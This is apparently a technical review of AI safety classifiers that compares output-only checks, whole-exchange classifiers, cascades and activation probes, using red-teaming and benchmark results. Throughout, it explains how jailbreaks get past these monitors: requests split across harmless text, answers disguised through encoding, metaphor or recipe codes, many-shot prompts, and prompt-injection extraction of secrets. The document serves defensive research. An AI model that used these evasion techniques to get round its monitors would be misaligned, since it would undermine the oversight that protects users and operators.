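In the best-known test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for finding faults. It estimates that 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why the paper's summary says "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

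The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a public product. The result also came from both classifiers working together. None of the successful attacks used many-shot prompts, and Sharma and colleagues say the output classifier defends against them. But the input classifier read those prompts too, so we can't tell from the test which of the two stopped them.

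The team came closer to separating the two by replaying a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against several versions of the system. It counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer.

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
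| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |
| Safety training and output classifier | not reported |

The missing result, the attack success rate with the output classifier alone, matters most for an output-only check, but the other results only place it within a wide range. Adding the output classifier to the input classifier lowered the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. If its threshold and the model's answers stayed the same, the output classifier alone would stop at least those attacks, so the success rate would be at most 12.5%. It couldn't be below 0.5%, because that share of attacks got past both classifiers. The prompts were also unusual because people had written them to defeat the two classifiers together. The team thinks the unguarded rates were so low because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

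The usually quoted figures come from a later version, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The team tested it on 5,681 synthetic attacks that used techniques missing from its training data, after removing prompts that failed even against an unrestricted model. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The 0.38-point rise in refusals on the 5,000 ordinary conversations amounts to only 19 conversations. The sample was random, so a few of these may have deserved a refusal, although The Decoder (2025) described them as harmless requests. Mistakes were more common in chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of advanced science.

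All of those results, including the 23.7% increase in compute, are for the two classifiers together. The output classifier probably added very little of that compute, because it was the same size as the other classifier and read only about 3% of the tokens. If compute is proportional to tokens read, it accounts for about 0.7 of the 23.7 points. An operator who used it alone would avoid nearly all the added compute, but the paper doesn't show how much protection would remain.

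One result concerns the output classifier's timing specifically. The team ran 10,000 attacks, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. The team then took the answers that only the output classifier had blocked, cut each one where its score had crossed the threshold, and asked a language model whether the visible part was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, which the paper reports as 1.17% of all attacks. Dividing by the number of answers the classifier stopped would measure its timing better, but the paper doesn't give that number. If the classifier stopped 2,000 answers, for example, almost 6% of its stops came too late.

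### Guarding a known secret

Filtering output is much easier when the goal is to protect a password. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including an access token, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off. A second copy of the model attacked it by prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the operator's instructions. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and developed new ones from those that had worked best. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defenses.

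The team tried nine configurations. Five used a single defense other than an output filter, such as a classifier on the input or instructions never to reveal credentials, and all failed badly within 300 rounds. The output filter was ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing certain text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked when it was used, either alone or with the other defenses.

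The paper says this result covers 15,000 attacks in six runs, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. The 15,000 figure would be right for the three runs of the filter alone, or for the three with all the defenses. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding of zero leaks, but it suggests caution about the paper's other totals.

The team compared the full set of defenses with the same set minus the output filter. Without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. Each complete secret in a reply added 0.30 to its leak score, and none of the 23 scored more than 0.10, so the model had revealed its assigned name or a few phrases from its instructions, but no complete secret. The comparison shows that the filter stopped small leaks. The evidence that secrets would otherwise have escaped comes from the runs with weaker defenses, in which secrets did escape.

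The filter and the scoring program also used the same method, a search for exact text, so both would have missed a password spelled out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention rewording and encoding as ways around both programs. Their count of zero leaks therefore means that no exact copies got through, as expected from a filter that searches for them. They report no test on harmless traffic, so the number of legitimate replies the filter would block is unknown.

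Even so, a known secret is much easier to detect than harmful advice. The operator has the exact string before the conversation begins, and the string is very unlikely to appear in a reply by accident, so a program can search for it without judging what the reply means. Harmful advice can appear in countless wordings, many of which share their vocabulary with legitimate chemistry, and it stays useful after translation or paraphrase. A password is useless to an attacker who can't recover it exactly, so there are fewer ways to disguise it, though encoding is still one of them. Operators can also avoid the problem by keeping passwords out of prompts, as Deep and colleagues recommend, but they can't remove a model's knowledge of chemistry so easily.

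### Choosing what to score and when to stop

An operator who builds an output-only check has to decide how much text it scores at a time. A check that scores the complete answer has the most evidence, and if the operator withholds the answer until the verdict, nothing harmful reaches the user. But many people would find that wait annoying in a chat. Scoring the answer while the model is still writing it avoids the wait, but each verdict is then based on less evidence.

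An output-only check may not need to read much of the answer. Mishra and colleagues tested classifiers trained on complete answers by giving them only the beginnings. With 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of the score they got on complete answers, on a measure that combines precision and recall. But they could also read the prompt. A check without the prompt would probably need more of the answer, because openings like "First, prepare the following materials" fit harmless and harmful answers equally well.

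A classifier can score every token with little computation if it stores its work on the earlier tokens and processes only the newest one. The guard built by Lenin and colleagues took about 24 milliseconds to process one new token in each of 64 answers at once, or 0.37 milliseconds per token. It delays the user only if it is slower than the model writing the answer. The guard was trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so for very long answers its developers score one stretch from the start and another from the end. This roughly doubles the length it can cover, but it could still miss a harmful passage in the middle of a much longer answer.

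The threshold has to allow for the number of scores in an answer. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, a 607-token answer would have about a 0.6% chance of at least one, which is above the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its whole system. The true figure would be lower because scores for neighboring tokens are correlated, but an operator should still set the threshold using the highest score in each complete answer, not the scores of individual tokens.

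Requiring more than one high score reduces false alarms. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) can wait until it has found *k* harmful tokens, a number the operator chooses. If *k* is large, the monitor can't catch very short harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues avoided this by stopping an answer after one score of at least 0.975 or two in a row of at least 0.70. Operators should base thresholds on their own traffic rather than copy these, because at these settings the guard flagged 14.3% of the harmless answers in its benchmarks, many of which dealt with sensitive subjects. Anthropic chose its input and output thresholds together, under a limit on the whole system's false positives, so an operator who dropped the input classifier would have to choose a new output threshold.

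A guard that is better at stopping an answer when harm begins can be less accurate overall. In an earlier round of their work, Lenin and colleagues compared two versions of their guard. One detected 72.6% of harm that began partway through an answer, against 47.6% for the other, but its overall benchmark score was lower (76.3 against 81.0). They released the kind with the better overall score but suggest that operators who care most about early stopping may prefer the other.

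Even a well-timed stop usually comes after the first harmful words. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can't let any harmful text through on the most dangerous subjects to hold back a short buffer, so that the check always reads slightly ahead of the user. A longer buffer gives more protection but a longer initial delay. It has to be at least as long as the text between where the harm begins and where the check stops the answer. Operators can measure that length by marking where the harm begins in a sample of flagged answers.

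The application also needs to handle unfinished answers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that when a classifier stops Claude midway, the interface returns the partial text with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Software that checks only for errors will miss this because the response counts as successful. The application must then remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or further requests will fail too. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text, but users may have already read or copied what appeared on their screens.

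Developers can also send the request to another model, though its answer needs checking too. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes two ways to do this: the second model can start the answer again or continue from the partial text. Starting again seems safer if the partial text may be harmful, since the second model could otherwise build on it.

Even when the check works correctly, faults in the surrounding software can let flagged output reach the user. During Anthropic's red-teaming, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The team then found that the output classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Testing only the classifier's scores would have missed the error, so operators should also test what reaches the user.

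## Finding the harm that the output alone does not show

How much harm an output-only check misses for want of the conversation depends on what kinds of harmful answers the model gives.

### Three kinds of harmful answer

Suppose someone asks a model how to break into a neighbor's shed, and it replies with a plan for forcing the door unseen. A reader can tell that this answer is harmful without seeing the question, so an output-only check can catch it. When the check misses an answer like this, better training data or a larger classifier may fix the problem.

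Suppose the user lists three evenings and asks which is best for the break-in, and the model answers "Thursday". The harm depends on the context, so a check that reads only the output cannot detect it, just as it cannot with a bare "yes". Such an answer also tells the user little, since the user had to supply the options. Many harmful answers contain more for a check to notice, such as "Thursday, because he works late and the lane is dark". An operator could tell the model to answer in full sentences that restate the question, but a user can ask for one-word answers or fill the prompt with examples of them.

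The model might disguise the whole plan by writing it with the letters reversed, which anyone can undo and an output-only check could learn to undo. Or the user might explain what each ingredient stands for, and the model might then write the plan as a recipe in which the shed is an oven. An output-only check doesn't see that explanation. It might still learn to flag recipes that make no sense as cooking, but it would also flag some strange and innocent ones.

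A check that reads only the output can also flag harmless text. A list of phrases that scammers use looks worrying on its own, but it is useful in a training course for bank staff.

### The weaknesses in Anthropic's first system

Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's first system, which paired an input classifier with an output-only one. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a longer text that looks harmless. The input classifier finds no harmful request, but the model can reassemble the pieces and answer. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer.

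Splitting the request does not affect an output-only check, which never reads the request. If the model answers plainly, the check should flag the openly harmful answer, so attackers also had the model disguise its answer when necessary. But splitting weakened the system as a whole, because the input classifier was supposed to block prompts that set up a code and could miss such a prompt when it arrived in pieces.

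Some of the disguises, such as metaphors and riddles, made no sense without the prompt. Many others, like base64, can be read from the output alone, so a better output-only check could catch them. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the successful attacks were of each kind, so we can't tell how much of the weakness came from withholding the conversation and how much from using a classifier that hadn't learned to read disguises. To fix this, Anthropic used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in its conversation. That addresses both causes, so its success doesn't separate them either.

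### What examples can teach

Examples can make a model give answers whose harm depends on context. Anil and colleagues measured this with personality questions, where the harmful answers were just "yes" or "no". But those questions were about the model's own character, and none was a request for help with anything dangerous.

Examples alone might teach a model a disguise good enough to get past a check, but this is an inference that no study found so far has tested. Dai and Patel's models copied an opening phrase, which is much easier than keeping up a disguise through a long technical answer.

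### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising an answer can make it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, and had it reason through each problem before choosing. It got 74.2% right when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split the request and disguised the output. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than guessing, and the second removed about half of its advantage over guessing.

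Neither attack used a disguise that requires the prompt to decode, so the test did not directly measure how much performance is lost with the disguises an output-only check is least able to catch. Both attacks also split the request, so the figures don't separate the effect of the disguise from the effect of splitting. A multiple-choice test may also understate the damage to long instructions, where one wrong step can spoil the result. The gap between the two scores still worries Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce performance less.

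Measuring the loss on real harmful requests is difficult. The judge needs expert knowledge, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this with a system prompt, with fine-tuning, or by rewording arithmetic problems so that they mentioned things like bombs. They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated

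tax = (B − J) / B.

B is the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right. J is the share that the jailbroken model gets right among those it answers. If B is 80% and J is 60%, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied widely between attacks, even between those that succeeded about equally often. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the first complies produced a tax of up to 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. The highest tax in any experiment was 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku held up better on the reworded arithmetic. Some attacks got answers from it more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy fell by at most 26%. Neither harder mathematics nor a smaller model consistently raised the tax.

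Many-shot prompts with 50, 100 or 200 examples were among the attacks that reduced the model's accuracy least, largely preserving it on both mathematics and biosecurity questions. However, they often failed to get an answer. On the biosecurity questions, they succeeded less than 20% of the time when a system prompt instructed the 70B model to refuse. That low rate makes the tax less certain, because J covers only the questions the model answered. If those were easier than the rest, the true tax is higher.

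Those examples taught the model to answer in an ordinary format. If the examples taught it to disguise its answers instead, its performance might drop only slightly, as in a many-shot attack, or by the larger amount that Anthropic measured. Nobody has published a test of such a prompt.

A tester should confirm that a disguised answer is still useful before counting it toward H(n), for example by applying the half-the-detail standard from Anthropic's red-teaming. An answer too garbled to be useful is a failed attack and should not be counted as a success for the check.

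### How much the conversation adds to detection

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest early evidence. The researchers built DiaSafety, a collection of about 11,000 messages with replies, and tried to remove every reply that was unsafe by itself. One of their examples is "I think so", which is harmless alone but unsafe as a reply to a racist claim. They trained classifiers to sort the replies into safe ones and five unsafe kinds, and compared the results with and without the preceding message. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that deserved the flag) with recall.

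| Kind of reply | With the message | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Offends the user | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Gives unqualified medical advice | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Agrees with something toxic | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Average | 84.0 | 70.6 |

The message raised the average by 13.4 points. A score of 70.6 without it is surprisingly high for replies that people had judged safe when they read them alone. One reason is that some kinds of reply have a recognizable vocabulary. Medical advice, for example, mentions medicines, so the message added only 3.6 points there. The safe and unsafe replies also came partly from different sources, and a classifier may have learned their styles. Such clues would be less reliable in a real service, so 70.6 probably overstates how well a check that can't see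 the conversation would do. But DiaSafety also leaves out openly harmful replies, which an output-only check handles best. The 13.4-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of what context would add on ordinary traffic.

Sun and colleagues also tested two existing toxicity detectors, Perspective API and Detoxify. On the replies alone, their F1 scores for unsafe replies were 11.5 and 9.9. Adding the preceding message raised the scores to 57.7 and 56.9, compared with 48.1 for random guessing, but made the detectors worse at recognizing safe replies. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic language in the users' messages, so the detectors were mostly reacting to those messages and detected little about how the replies related to them.

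In the October 2026 study by Mishra and colleagues, the prompt's label (malicious or benign) matched the exchange's label (harmful or safe) in only 50.46% of 41,944 prompt-answer pairs. About 53% of the prompts were malicious and 3.66% of the exchanges were harmful, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would match about 47% of the time.

The team compared classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes how well a classifier ranks harmful items above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the same as the share of harmful items, which was 0.036 in this test.

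After fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.052 on the prompt alone and 0.885 with the answer added. This gap makes the prompts look less informative than they are, because the classifier was trained on prompts together with their answers. The other four classifiers were trained the same way and scored 0.38 to 0.51 on the prompt alone, so the prompts did contain useful clues. With the answer added, those four scored 0.65 to 0.71.

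These results show how much it helps a check to see the answer as well as the prompt. An operator whose check sees only the answer needs to know how much adding the prompt would help, but Mishra and colleagues did not measure this because they never withheld the prompt.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test of safety checks in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and had Llama Guard 3 judge answers with and without the prompts. When it saw the prompts, it passed 16% of the harmful answers to harmful prompts despite recognizing the prompts as harmful. That share rose to 26% when it judged the answers without the prompts. With the prompts in view, it also passed another 25% of these answers after judging the prompts safe. If that second share stayed the same without the prompts, recall (the share of these harmful answers it caught) fell from 59% to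 49%.

Removing the prompt also reduced the share of safe answers to harmful prompts that were wrongly flagged, from 4% to 1%. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that a harmful prompt leads the classifier to flag the answer largely regardless of its content. They note that the answers in their test usually reveal the harm by themselves, which supports this reading. But some of the ten-point rise in missed answers could come from answers whose harm is clear only with the prompt. Without the prompt, the classifier flagged fewer answers, both harmful and safe, much as it would with a higher threshold. Lowering the threshold might have caught some of the missed answers.

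Earlier results on openly harmful answers are mixed. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary language models to judge the prompt, the answer, or both. The harmful prompts ended in text that a program had optimized to make models comply. The table gives the F1 scores of two of the judges on answers from three models.

| Judge | Model that answered | Answer alone | Prompt and answer |
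|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | Vicuna | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 2 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 | Mistral | 82.5 | 86.2 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| Vicuna | Llama 2 | 91.0 | 78.8 |
| Vicuna | Mistral | 85.3 | 84.7 |

GPT-4 did as well or slightly better with the prompt, while Vicuna, a much weaker model, sometimes did worse. Brown and colleagues counted an answer to a harmful prompt as harmful if it contained no refusal words, so some of the "harmful" answers may have been useless. Their test also started from only 100 harmful requests. The results don't suggest that a check needs the prompt to recognize openly harmful answers, but the test contains almost nothing about the other two kinds.

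The choice of test questions can bias comparisons like these. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, used two public collections of answers that people had labeled safe or unsafe. Simple classifiers that read only the prompt could often predict which answers were unsafe. Their chance of ranking a random safe answer as safer than a random unsafe one was 0.68 to 0.73 on one collection and 0.74 to 0.83 on the other, where guessing would give 0.5. When Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, that chance fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on the first collection and exactly 0.5 on the second.

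In an unmatched test, part of a whole-exchange check's score can therefore come from recognizing risky prompts, whatever the model answered. On the second collection's matched answers, basic statistical classifiers that read only the answer still scored 0.73 to 0.84. They were far less accurate than a good guard, but their scores show that answers alone can reveal a good deal even when the prompt gives no clue.

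These studies suggest that reading the conversation helps little in detecting openly harmful answers and much more in detecting answers whose harm depends on context. None of them tests disguised output separately. An operator can't take a general figure from them, because the benefit depends on the mix of answers its service produces.

### Labeling the same answers twice

An operator can measure that mix by having people label the same answers with and without the conversation. Sun and colleagues used a similar procedure to build DiaSafety. Their annotators first judged the reply alone and, if it looked safe, judged it again with the preceding message.

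The sample shouldn't consist only of answers that the existing check flagged, because the check already catches those. Better sources are random answers from the service's logs, answers that users complained about, and harmful answers saved from many-shot tests. The operator should mix in harmless answers, preferably to the same prompts. Otherwise the labelers will soon guess that everything they see is harmful.

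Labelers have to read the answer alone before they read the conversation, or different people have to do the two readings, because labelers can't forget a conversation they have just read. For the answer-only reading, they should have a decoder and a translation tool. Without these, they would think they needed the conversation to judge an answer in base64, when they only needed to decode it. For technical subjects, they also need to know enough to recognize a dangerous answer.

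Suppose that labelers who read the full conversation find 300 harmful answers. The answer-only reading might divide them as follows (the figures are invented).

| Answer read alone | Number | What could catch it |
|---|---:|---|
| Clearly harmful | 240 | An ordinary output-only check |
| Harmful once decoded or translated | 35 | An output-only check trained on disguises |
| Looks harmless | 25 | Probably only a check that reads the conversation |

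The last row holds 25 of the 300 answers, or about 8%. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 12%. At a low false-positive rate, an output-only check could probably catch at most the other 275, a recall of about 92%. If it caught 95% of those, its overall recall would be 87%. It would then miss 13% of harmful answers instead of 5%, so 2.6 times as many would reach users. The 92% limit is approximate because a classifier may pick up clues that people overlook, as the DiaSafety classifiers seem to have done.

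Some disagreements between the two readings will come from differences in judgment, not from the conversation. Two people labeled 1,050 exchanges for Mishra and colleagues, and although both saw the prompt and the answer, one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. To measure this ordinary disagreement, the operator should have two people label some answers under the same conditions. If they disagree on 6% of the answers, and labelers shown different amounts of the exchange disagree on 8%, most of the 8% may be ordinary differences of judgment. When a disagreement affects the result, a third person can read the answer and record which part of the conversation changed its meaning.

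The operator also needs to count answers that look harmful alone but are harmless in context, like the list of scam phrases. These are rare in random traffic, so they are easier to find in a sample of answers that the output-only check has flagged. The count shows how many users might avoid a wrong refusal if the check read the whole conversation.

Comparing the labels with the check's decisions then shows what to fix. If the check mostly misses clearly harmful answers, it needs better training, and letting it read the conversation may not help much. If it misses answers that only needed decoding, it needs training on disguised answers. The case for letting it read the conversation is strong only if it mostly misses answers that look harmless on their own.

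For many-shot prompts, the operator should repeat the audit with different numbers of examples. Suppose 8% of harmful answers look harmless on their own when the prompt has no examples. If that share rises to 30% with 256 examples, the examples are changing the form of the answers, and an output-only check will miss a larger share of them. If the share stays near 8% while harmful answers become much more common, the examples are mainly making the model more willing to comply.

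## Building a check that reads the whole exchange

A check that reads the conversation takes more compute than one that reads only the answer, because prompts are usually much longer than answers. Cunningham and colleagues built three such checks at Anthropic, each using less compute than the one before. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but outsiders can't verify its figures for compute and live traffic.

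### Scoring the prompt, then the answer

Anthropic's exchange classifier is a language model that runs alongside the one answering the user. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Once the answer begins, it rescores the exchange after each batch of new tokens, reading both the prompt and the answer so far. As in the older system, a score above the threshold ends the answer.

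In the burglary plan written as a recipe, the prompt explains what each ingredient stands for, and the classifier might give the prompt a score of 0.3 (these scores are invented). The recipe's title barely changes the score. When the recipe explains how to open the oven without waking the cook, the score might rise to 0.95, because the classifier can connect this step with the prompt.

Reading both the prompt and the reply also helps when an attacker scatters a request through a long text. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable once the model started to reply, because it tended to put the pieces back together in ways that looked like the codes the input classifier had learned to block.

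Processing a long prompt again after every batch of tokens would take a lot of computation, so the classifier stores its work on earlier tokens, as a streaming output-only check can. Later tokens don't change the stored results. An average exchange on Claude.ai has 19,323 tokens of prompt and 607 of answer. If the classifier scored it every 50 tokens, an interval chosen here for illustration, starting afresh each time would mean processing about 275,000 tokens. With stored results the total is 19,930, about a fourteenth as many. The reduction in computation is slightly smaller in practice, because the classifier still has to relate each new token to the stored ones.

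The team used its standard input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, instead of training a new one, and gave it the answer as well as the prompt. The paper doesn't explain why this worked, but the classifier's training probably helped in two ways. The training method that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 included attacks spread over several turns, so the training data probably contained assistant answers. The classifier had also been trained to detect attempts to set up a code.

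The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model that scored the answer, since the earlier output classifier was smaller than Haiku. The increase is still surprisingly large, because answers make up only about 3% of the text. Scoring tokens a few at a time probably takes much more compute per token than processing a prompt in one pass. Much of a long prompt may also have been processed and stored in earlier turns. Estimates based only on token counts, such as 0.7 percentage points for the first output classifier, are therefore probably too low.

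An operator could run an exchange classifier together with an output-only check, so that an attacker would have to get past both. Anthropic tested the exchange classifier alone because that was simpler. Red-teamers found serious jailbreaks against it less than half as often per attempt as against the older pair of classifiers.

### Sending suspicious cases to a second classifier

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little computation on all traffic, and a better one only on what the first flags. A check that refuses everything it flags can flag only a tiny share of traffic before users become annoyed. The first stage of a cascade doesn't refuse anything, so a mistaken flag only uses some extra computation and perhaps adds a short delay. The operator can therefore set a low threshold and accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful exchanges.

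Both stages of Anthropic's first cascade were exchange classifiers. The team fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 for the second stage and used a model about a third as large for the first. It set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when that stage was used alone. It set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal red-teaming. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage.

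Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a simple formula for the cost of a cascade:

C = C₁ + f × C₂.

Let C₁ and C₂ be the compute needed to run each stage on all traffic, and *f* the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. If C₂ is 1, C₁ is about 0.33 and *f* is 0.10, the total, C₁ + *f*C₂, is about 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Anthropic reported. Escalating fewer cases would therefore save little compute, and a large saving would require a lighter first stage.

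The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, mainly because its second-stage classifier had been updated. That classifier by itself used a third as much compute as the single exchange classifier, partly because of more efficient software. The cascade reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

A cascade stops a harmful answer only if both stages flag the exchange. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system's recall is about 93%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may concentrate on the weak first stage, because the stronger classifier never sees exchanges the first stage passes. In their tests, a cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone. They think the first stage filtered out harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged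 by mistake. They caution that this advantage could disappear against an attacker who looks for prompts the first stage reliably misses.

For many-shot prompts, the operator should measure the first stage's recall separately at each number of examples. A strong second stage can't make up for a first stage that stops flagging harmful exchanges at 256 examples.

### Reusing the answering model's work

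The answering model already processes the whole conversation, so a check can use the results of that work instead of running another model over the same text. Every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b.

Here a_t is the list of activations at token *t*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A standard function turns the score z_t into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%, 4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%. The probe's only input is the activations, but the activations at each token depend on everything before it, so the prompt and the answer so far both influence the score.

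Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much computation each kind of check needs for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But the operator of a probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally provide, and each new model needs its own probe.

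The 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on prompts alone, using questions about biological weapons. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier tested. The researchers explain that a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average when the rest of a long prompt is harmless. A moving average of the scores, which gives recent tokens more weight, largely avoided this problem.

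### Training the probe

For its 2026 system, Anthropic trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time. This prevents a single unusual token from stopping an answer. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10, their average is about −3.1, which corresponds to a probability of only 4%. The probe performed best with windows of around 16 tokens and worse with much longer ones. In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average so that it needs to store only one number between tokens.

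The harder problem is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless explanation of how to prepare a clean workspace, then A continues with instructions for making a weapon and B with a school experiment. Every token in A is labeled "harmful" and every token in B "harmless", even in the shared opening.

Ordinary training penalizes the probe equally for errors at every token. If the probe gives the opening a probability of harm *p*, the combined penalty there is −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = 0.5. That value correctly forecasts how these two conversations will end, but nothing harmful has appeared yet, and harmful endings are far rarer in real traffic than in the training data. A probe trained this way would give high scores to many ordinary conversations that start the same way.

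Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by weighting the penalty at each token according to the averaged score there. If s_t is the averaged score at token *t*, the weight is

v_t = e^(s_t) / Σ e^(s_k), summed over every position *k* in the exchange.

Tokens where the probe indicates harm most strongly receive nearly all the weight. The next table shows the effect with invented scores for an opening and a continuation of 50 positions each. A larger penalty pushes training harder to change the scores.

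| Conversation and scores | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: opening at −4, harmful part at 4 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| B: everything at −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B: one false alarm at 4, the rest at −4 | 0.06 | 3.89 |

In the first row, the probe gives the opening a low score and the weapon instructions a high one, as an operator would want. With equal weights, its penalty is still large because the opening of A has the wrong label. With Anthropic's weights, the opening counts for only about 0.03% of the total, so the penalty almost disappears. In the last row, the same weights produce a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm, which suits a system where one high score can end an answer.

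The 2025 output classifier could in principle stop an answer before the harm appeared, but the new weights do less to train a probe to raise its score that early. However, when Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe with the 2025 method, it let more attacks through.

On about 7,000 exchanges saved from red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, with all three thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so chemists and biologists may see more refusals than the overall rate suggests. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared.

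### Combining the probe and the classifier

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier's score is −2, the combined score is 0.20 and the system refuses. The classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, but only when it indicates fairly high confidence that the exchange is harmless.

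Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. When testing different combinations, the team chose each pair's weights on the same attacks it used to measure the results, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new attacks. This risk is small because equal weights worked almost as well.

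Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. But the 2025 study warned that probes might be weaker under direct attack, partly because the attacker is already trying to manipulate the model that supplies the activations. Red-teamers later found only one serious jailbreak against the complete system, but they were attacking the probe and the classifier together, so their results can't show how well the probe would do alone.

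### Compute and refusals

The next table compares the three new systems with Anthropic's version of the older pair. The compute figures show the compute used by the safeguard itself, with the older pair set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Refusal rate on live traffic | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Input classifier and output-only classifier | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
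| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The exchange classifier refused about half as many requests as the older pair, so reading the conversation didn't require more refusals. The final system needs about an eighth of the cascade's compute but refuses about 40% more requests. The cascade might be the better choice for an operator with modest traffic and many scientific users. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

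Small differences between the refusal rates may not mean much, because Anthropic collected them at different times and the systems guarded different models. The 0.050% rate comes from a December 2025 shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored live traffic in the background. The other rates come from the first week after each system went live.

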